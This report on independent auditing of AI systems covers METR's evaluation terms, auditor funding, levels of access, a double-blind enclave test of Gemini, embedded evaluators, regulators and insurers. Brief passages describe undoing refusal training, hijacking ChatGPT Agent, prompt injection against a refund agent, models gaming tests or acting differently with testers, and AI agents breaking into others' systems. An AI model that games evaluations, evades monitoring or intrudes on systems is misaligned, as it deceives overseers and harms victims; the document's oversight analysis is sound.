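METR did not consider any of these figures robust. On the most important question, whether the model could fully automate AI research, it still concluded that the model could not, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test results supplied by its client, OpenAI.

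OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR's informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and it says their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR had worked under the same kind of agreement when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. After another OpenAI review, Sato, a METR employee, listed some of the cuts, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist. Outsiders cannot confirm that such cuts were harmless, but a list at least shows them what kind of evidence is missing.

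METR obtained better terms for a joint study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The companies could remove private information about themselves, but they had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft one week before publication, as a courtesy. One concession, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was that a company could leave the study without METR telling anyone, provided it left before agreeing to let METR publish any of its private information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

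METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. An evaluator might reasonably leave out weak claims anyway, but METR's admission is better evidence of pressure than an outsider's suspicion would be.

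METR has nevertheless contradicted a developer in public. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. In a review published in May, METR said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. For a separate review of Anthropic's report on sabotage, METR had access to five passages that the company had removed from the public version, so readers could learn an outsider's view of text they could not see.

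Outside evaluators often have little time. The assessment window in the joint study was one month. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring of AI systems. Apollo Research runs a round of tests every couple of weeks on models from the developers it works with. Google gave outside testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. An evaluator who notices something strange near the end may have to either report a suspicion or leave it out.

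### How the evaluators are funded

METR does not charge for its evaluations and is funded mainly by donations. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does accept extensive free use of the companies' models. Free use creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee would, since METR cannot spend it on salaries, but a developer could still withdraw it, along with early access to new models.

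Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price for its work, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Under these norms, it refuses work where payment depends on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not take part in evaluating it. Apollo also says that it chooses what to publish, though it withholds information it considers dangerous.

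The Northeastern researchers made a good argument for paid audits. If people trusted only unpaid ones, they wrote, few auditors could afford the work, and universities would rely on unpaid students. Donations solve this problem for METR but might not support a whole profession. But fees give Apollo a direct reason to keep its clients happy, even when no payment depends on an audit's result.

Apollo has another possible conflict of interest. Its job advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* describes both testing models before release and "collaborating closely on mitigations" with developers. People who help to fix a model probably understand it better than anyone else outside the company, but if they later test the same model, they are partly assessing their own work.

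The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit think tank that promotes audits of frontier developers. It develops standards and tools and plans a few pilot audits, but does not intend to become a regular auditor. Its co-founder Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists foundations and individual donors among AVERI's funders, as well as the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI products and so has a commercial interest in audits. No donor provides more than half of the money.

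Brundage names no frontier developer as a donor to AVERI, but he also states no rule against taking their money. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered AVERI free use of their models. AVERI also accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, as long as they are not executives. METR would refuse donations from current employees, who may own shares in the companies that AVERI wants auditors to examine.

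## What auditors are allowed to see

Even an auditor with no financial ties to a company can report only on what it has seen. Regulators can sometimes force companies to hand over evidence, and Illinois law sets terms of access for auditors of frontier developers, but in most audits the company decides what the auditor sees.

### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor with black-box access to the résumé-scoring program can submit the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's. If the man's version gets 74 points and the woman's gets 66, that proves the program responds to names. Matching scores are much weaker evidence that it ignores them, because an auditor can test only a tiny fraction of all possible résumés.

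*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of access that go beyond black-box access. Grey-box access reveals some of a model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible answer. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers set during training), the activations (the numbers the model computes while processing an input) and the ability to retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the company built and uses the system, such as training data, source code and the company's own test results.

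Training records might show that the résumé program learned from the decisions of managers who preferred men. The auditor would then know where to look, but this would not prove that the finished program is biased, since engineers may have corrected for it. Internal documents show what a company meant to do, and interviews help establish whether it did it. For example, a release checklist might schedule the bias test before the launch, while the engineer who ran the test remembers running it a week after the launch. The engineer is more likely to mention this in private than in front of a manager.

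### The case against black-box audits

As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone much beyond black-box access. They argue that audits limited to black-box access are not rigorous enough.

An auditor limited to queries has to guess which inputs will make a model fail. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output furthest towards a failure. On image-recognition systems, this works far better than guessing. Text is harder, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, but researchers have adapted the method. Some of the resulting attacks look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

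White-box access can also uncover abilities that do not appear in normal use. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge may remain. Researchers have almost entirely undone this training by retraining models on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who does the same can learn what a thief could do with stolen weights. An auditor who can only query the model may be unable to tell whether a refusal comes from the model itself or from a separate filter, and a thief could run the model without that filter.

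Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can compare the answers it gives to conservatives and liberals. An auditor with white-box access can also train a classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander in this way. That would be stronger evidence than matching answers, but the tools for interpreting activations are imperfect, so the failure might only mean that the classifier was weak.

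*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because queries show how the actual system behaves, work on any kind of model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. Auditors can also use methods developed on other models. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models, whose internals researchers could study.

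An auditor can prove that a hiring tool scores women lower by querying it. But to support a claim that a frontier model *cannot* help someone build a weapon, the auditor needs evidence that no prompt or retraining would unlock the ability, and Casper and colleagues are right that queries provide little such evidence.

### Security and trade secrets

Companies object to deeper access mainly because of the risk of leaks. Weights are extremely expensive to produce, and anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

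One proposal is to keep the weights on the company's servers and let auditors send in programs to run on them. Auditors could first develop these programs on a mock version of the model. But some results would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights, so the company would need a way to object to particular requests, and someone would have to rule on its objections. Auditors could also work on site in a secure room, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and legal penalties already discourage leaks in financial auditing.

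Casper and colleagues think such measures could make auditors about as safe as a company's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. That seems plausible for an auditor with one client. But Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies that share an auditor may worry about their secrets reaching each other. Few people have the skills for this work, so companies will often have to share auditors.

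In December 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models still had only black-box access. A few government institutes had tested deeper access, including access to internal documents and the reasoning that models write before answering.

### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support.

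| Level | What the auditor can see | Typical length | What the auditor still assumes | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, some internal information and interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | The company's statements are true | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training data and logs, records of incidents and decisions, and wider interviews | Months | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
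| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, the training data, and any process or decision the auditor wants to examine | Several years | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, the computing hardware and surprise inspections | Continuous | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

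Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable at the time. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and the dates they gave for reaching both depended on large investments beginning soon. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage one of the first AAL-1 audits.

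An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that, in three weeks of testing, it found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated some of the company's own tests and confirmed that customers were using the model it examined. Neither auditor could rule out that the company had secretly trained a second model. An AAL-3 auditor would track the company's computing power to detect large hidden training runs. AAL-4 is for situations where people expect cheating, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

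Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a frontier developer, so the access these audits require is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a company that advertised its level without the findings could mislead customers.

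Greater access also doesn't help an auditor who lacks a good test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a company's tests because it learned in training to game them.

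### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret from developers. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in training data, and later models may score well because they were trained on the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Contracts can forbid a developer to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply.

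In August 2026 Google announced a trial intended to reduce the need for this trust. AVERI, the think tank that promotes audits of frontier developers, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, and were designed to draw out harmful answers on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the evaluators' prompts or the model's responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

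The test ran inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated the process.

1. **Checking the software.** The enclave produces a digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a secret key derived from numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip. Each side compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If someone has altered the software, the fingerprints will differ.

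2. **Approving the code.** Each side submits the code it wants to run, and nothing runs until both have approved it. Either side may black out parts that contain trade secrets. The hidden parts may then use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

3. **Running the test.** The weights and the prompts travel to the enclave over encrypted connections. The model answers the prompts there, and the enclave then shuts down. In this trial, AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them.

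An earlier trial, by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. The Gemini trial showed that organisations would entrust real secrets to such a system. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the extra computing power needed, which is under 5%.

AVERI still had to trust Google in two ways. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and neither AVERI's inspection nor the agreed list covered all of it. Google also owned both the model and the cloud computer, and its services signed and verified the report on what software the enclave was running. AVERI therefore relied on Google for part of the proof that Google could not read AVERI's prompts. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026),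 does not mention these limits, though the technical report discloses them.

Trask and colleagues give no scores, so the public cannot learn from the trial how safe the model is. The trial also used a single graphics chip, while much larger models would need many. The test it protected was still a black-box test, in which AVERI did not see training records or interview staff. A company could pass a perfectly secret test while refusing to show an auditor anything else.

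### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so immediately (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

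The proposal followed several safety incidents in the industry. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave differently with people they identify as testers. Apollo has an interest in the idea, since it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But its point about timing is sound, because an auditor who arrives just before a release cannot prevent harm that happened during training.

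Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop, follow decisions about it and talk to employees directly, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. The consulting company Accenture will also evaluate Anthropic's models. Accenture helps businesses deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting such models.

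The right to publish does not cover everything an evaluator learns. Amodei's plan allows limited redactions, and Anthropic says it cannot share some information publicly because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Withholding commercially sensitive information could hide a lot. For example, if an evaluator discovered that a company had halved its safety testing to free up computing power for a new model, the company might want to redact the figures that prove it.

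More than 100 researchers and other experts, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for a time limit on the redaction process and would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board, disclose the terms of their access, be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and keep their funding if they reach unwelcome conclusions. The letter does not specify who should settle disagreements between evaluators and companies over redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediators for disputes over access, and these mediators could also rule on redactions.

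Critics also worry that embedded auditors will become colleagues of the people they audit. Amodei cited the government examiners who work inside large banks as a precedent. But bank regulators have failed to prevent major collapses, and after a crisis critics often accuse them of having been too close to the banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a law dean and expert on bank regulation, acknowledges this problem in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage.

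Even an honest evaluator may start to see risks as engineers do after a year of sharing an office with them and relying on them for explanations. METR admits that its need for good relations with companies affected even a one-month study. Permanent access could increase that pressure, since the evaluator would have more to lose. The open letter recommends embedding several organisations and letting them publish their disagreements, which would make it easier to notice if one had become too lenient.

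Hill also objects that the evaluators would have no power to act. Bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity or replace its managers, whereas Anthropic's evaluators can only investigate and report. If a company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, she says, they closely resemble an internal compliance department. The comparison is fair on enforcement, but a compliance department cannot normally publish its criticisms. The right to publish is therefore the most valuable part of Amodei's offer, and broad redactions would do the most damage to it.

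Other companies may offer less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged employee-level access, and in November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of the pledge.

### Researchers without a contract

Researchers who test a system without the company's permission have no confidentiality agreement to stop them publishing. But they can usually see only what the system shows its users, and the company can shut them out, as Facebook did in 2021.

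Auditors may face legal action because a test for bias may require fake accounts, and a test of safeguards may require requests that the terms of service forbid. In the United States, a company could invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later audited pymetrics, joined a lawsuit challenging that law because they wanted to create fictitious job seekers on hiring websites. In 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that merely breaking a website's terms of service was not a crime under the Act. Companies could still close accounts or sue for breach of contract.

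A safe harbour would protect researchers who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want both policymakers and developers to create safe harbours, but only for people who follow established best practices. They also warn of a "liability gap", in which careless auditors could avoid responsibility for harm they caused.

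For example, a researcher might find a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon. A safe harbour could protect a researcher who reports the prompt privately to the developer and later publishes a summary, but not one who posts the working prompt online. If the protection is only a company's promise, the company can set narrow conditions or withdraw the promise after an embarrassing discovery. A law would be more dependable, though legislators would have to define good faith. Researchers would still have only black-box access unless the safe harbour also gave them a right to see more.

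## Audits by regulators

A company can refuse to give an outside researcher access, but it may have to give access to a regulator. Where the law allows, a regulator can demand documents, question staff and fine the company for refusing. It can also order the company to fix problems, while a hired auditor can only recommend fixes. Because the company doesn't hire the regulator, the regulator doesn't lose work by reporting problems.

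Regulators may also lack expertise, because AI companies can usually pay more for people who understand the technology. A short-staffed agency may wait for complaints instead of looking for problems, as New York City's consumer agency has mostly done with the hiring law. Politicians also set an agency's budget and often choose its leaders, so the agency may go easy on a company the government likes or pursue one that has annoyed the government.

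### The UK's audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, audited companies that make or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. The ICO can order an audit by issuing an assessment notice, but it audited only companies that agreed. A company with something to hide could have refused, so those that took part may have been more careful than the rest of the market.

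The auditors still found serious problems. According to Mondaq's *AI tools in recruitment*, some tools guessed a candidate's gender and ethnicity from their name, and some let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics, a legal category that includes race and disability. Some also seemed to collect far more personal data than they needed. The auditors also found too little accuracy testing.

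Guessing ethnicity from names can also undermine a company's own checks for bias. If the software counts a Black applicant called Emily Clark as white, her rejection will not show up in the figures for Black applicants, and enough such mistakes could make a biased tool look fair.

The ICO made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools*. The ICO (2024) reported that the companies accepted every recommendation at least partially. But the companies had volunteered for the audits and knew that the ICO could fine companies that break data protection law. Accepting a recommendation is also only a promise to act on it, and a company that partially accepts one may leave out the expensive part.

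The ICO published a summary of the audits as a group, which is of limited use to an employer choosing between two tools. To help employers choose, it also published questions for them to ask suppliers.

The audits were narrower than their subject suggests. They did not cover generative AI or tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools*. Their criteria came from data protection law, which mainly governs how companies handle personal information. An auditor can check that a tool collects only the data it needs and that candidates are told how it works, without comparing how often it recommends Black and white applicants. Bommasani and colleagues made that comparison for pymetrics.

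### The Dutch review of government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines how the Dutch government spends money and carries out its policies. It is independent of the ministers whose work it checks. But it can only make recommendations to them and to Parliament, so it has less power over a ministry than the ICO has over a company.

When the Court decided to audit algorithms, the government had no set of basic requirements for them. The Court therefore wrote its own, in consultation with many government organisations, and published them with *Understanding algorithms* (2021). They cover five subjects:

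- who is responsible for the algorithm and what it is for
- the quality of the model and its data
- privacy
- IT controls, such as who can change the code
- ethics, including whether citizens can understand and challenge a decision

An auditor examining a program that helps award housing benefit might ask who is responsible for a wrong decision, whether the income data are up to date, and where a rejected applicant can object.

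The results suggest that the Court did not set easy requirements, even though it had consulted organisations it might later audit. Six of the nine algorithms failed, as the Court reported in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime is likely. The office responsible for identity documents could not verify for itself whether an algorithm was judging passport photographs correctly, because it had outsourced the work.

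The Court chose the nine algorithms, each from a different organisation, through a risk analysis, according to its report *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). We therefore cannot use the failure rate of two in three to estimate how many of the government's other algorithms would fail.

The Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets. The Court warned that doing so also carried risks, because staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An auditor who counts every withdrawn system as a success could miss these risks.

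Later findings give little sign that the review changed practice across the government. In July 2024, the Dutch data protection authority warned that government agencies were still widely using algorithms that discriminate, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). That October, the Court of Audit published a survey of 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tried. Around half had not had a proper risk assessment, and only 5% were in the official register of algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

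This is weak evidence about the 2022 audit. The survey covered far more systems and did not retest the original nine, so the organisations that failed may have fixed their algorithms while others left theirs unchanged. But it suggests that auditing nine systems and publishing the criteria was not enough to make the rest of the government follow them.

### Government testing of frontier models

The UK and the United States have government teams that test frontier models. The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their staff try to get models to help with things such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for ways around the safeguards. Neither body started with a legal power to demand a model, so both depend on agreements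 with developers.

In 2025 both bodies tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI described the results in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent. The attack worked about half the time and would have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute, which had access to versions of the models without some of their protections, sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

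These tests found faults, and OpenAI fixed them without a legal order. But it had good commercial reasons to fix a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' sessions, and the fix took only a day. The case doesn't show what a developer would do if a government tester recommended delaying a major release by three months.

Politicians can also change what these bodies look for. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes", and their governments renamed them in 2025. The UK government said at the time that its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so the institute's work offers little to a job applicant worried about discrimination.

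### The US executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary way for developers to have their models tested before release.

Under the order, the agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold for the results. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of government systems, decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which get the model early so they can strengthen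 their defences.

The order explicitly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models, so a developer can decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the tests show. The tests also fit the definition of an evaluation better than that of an audit, because the threshold identifies models powerful enough to deserve attention but does not set a safety standard that a model can pass or fail. The tests are classified, so outsiders cannot judge their quality.

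The White House chose not to oversee all new models, calling such oversight "government overreach", according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). In May, Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version of the order, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, approved of the voluntary approach but objected to the NSA director's discretion. He told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. This is a prediction rather than evidence of abuse, but the NSA director answers to the president, and a secret test with a vague threshold would make abuse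 hard to detect.

The US government can also compel developers to act outside this framework. Later in June, Anthropic cut off access to two powerful models to comply with a national security order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Developers may show government testers less if they come to fear that what they reveal could lead to a similar order.

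### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Office enforces the relevant parts of the European Union's AI Act and has been able to compel developers to cooperate since August 2, 2026. Before then, it had to rely on their goodwill. For example, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

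Suppose the Commission doubts a developer's claim that its model cannot help someone make a biological weapon. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand the developer's test results and other documents. If these do not settle the matter, Article 92 lets it test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. If the tests raise a serious and well-supported concern, it can require better safeguards under Article 93. It can also restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. The developer may instead offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

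The Commission set out how it would run such tests in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July. It can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the level that the company's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. That would help keep the test questions secret from the developer, as the secure enclave did in the Gemini trial, but the Commission would still need a way to check that the logging was off.

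The regulation also requires the Commission to weigh an outside expert's independence before appointing them, including whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. A stricter rule might leave the Commission with hardly anyone to appoint, because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that make them. The developer can object to an expert but does not choose or pay them.

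Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the limit at 1% for companies that refuse to provide information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3% limit to these refusals too. If the limit for refusals were much lower, a company might find it cheaper to refuse an evaluation than to be caught breaking the rules.

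The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies and dealt mostly with safety and copyright, The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks had to answer extra questions. Such requests are a preliminary step and may not lead to a formal investigation.

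The AI Office also sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It had found the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. A hired auditor given the same incomplete documents could only complain or resign.

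Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, which happened during testing. Much of the Act concerns models that companies have put on the European market, and the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

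As of early December 2026, the Commission was known to have used only one of these powers against a developer, the power to request information. It had not announced an evaluation, a fine or a recall. Four months is a short time for a regulator, however. Christoph points out that when the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened several cases in the first year but issued no fines in them.

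Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than the law. In July the AI Office had 145 employees, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). It therefore had roughly one compliance employee for every company that received a request in August. The Commission has proposed hiring another 38 people, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This seems sensible, since a thorough evaluation of even one frontier model could occupy much of the safety team.

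The Commission also faces pressure from the United States. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most leading AI developers are American, so any large fine under the AI Act could start a trade dispute. Officials might therefore hesitate to impose one even when the evidence is strong.

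Regulating hiring tools is mostly the job of national authorities, which are further behind. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission their contact point for enforcing the AI Act by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, until December 2027.

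### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded evidence from AI companies without auditing them. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had issued subpoenas (legally binding demands) to Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

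This is an investigation, not an audit. An auditor reports on each item in a list of criteria, including those the company meets, while an investigator suspects that someone broke the law and looks for evidence to confirm or dispel that suspicion. The FTC is using its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. For example, if a developer told customers that it tested every model for dangerous abilities but skipped the tests for one of them, the FTC might call that deceptive without having to work out how dangerous the model was.

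An investigation can reach evidence that a commissioned audit would miss, because executives must answer questions they would rather avoid. Anthropic has said that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. But if the FTC drops the case, it may never publish what it learned. Customers could not then conclude that Anthropic's models are safe, since the FTC might have closed the case because the evidence was weak, the law did not cover the conduct, or its priorities had changed.

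## Audits by insurers

An insurer that covers an AI product has to pay when the product causes certain kinds of loss, so it has a financial reason to learn how risky the product is. In an underwriting audit, the insurer assesses that risk before setting the price and terms of cover. Insurers have none of the legal powers of the European Commission or the FTC. But business customers often insist that their suppliers carry insurance, so a company that can't get cover may lose sales.

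### From application to claim

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that answers customers' questions for online shops and can issue refunds. A criminal might trick the agent into refunding purchases that were never made. The company asks an insurer for a policy that pays up to $10 million a year.

A company that wants insurance for an AI agent used by shops starts by filling in an application. The insurer asks which model the agent runs on, how many shops use it, what it can do without human approval and what has gone wrong so far. The company knows far more about this than the insurer does. Companies that expect trouble also have more reason to buy cover, so the insurer can't assume that its applicants are typical. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

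The insurer may then have someone test the agent. Testers could pose as customers and try to talk it into refunds they aren't owed, or hide instructions in a message that it will read. Insurers normally set prices from records of past claims, but AI products change so fast that old claims are a poor guide. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), wants to base prices on attack tests instead. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, he described the test results as synthetic data that insurers can feed straight into their pricing models.

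Testing an AI agent can measure how often attacks succeed, but the insurer still has to guess how many there will be. Suppose 50 of 5,000 test attacks succeed, or 1%, and each successful attack costs $20,000. The insurer should expect losses of $200,000 a year if criminals attack the agent 1,000 times, and $2,000 if they attack it ten times.

Next, the insurer quotes a price or refuses cover. It can also offer less cover than the company requested, for example by excluding refunds above $1,000 or making the company pay the first $50,000 of any loss.

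The insurer may set conditions, such as human approval for large refunds or notice before the model is replaced. Retesting during the year shows whether the agent still resists the attacks it resisted when first tested. Without retesting, the insurer could be covering a different product from the one it assessed.

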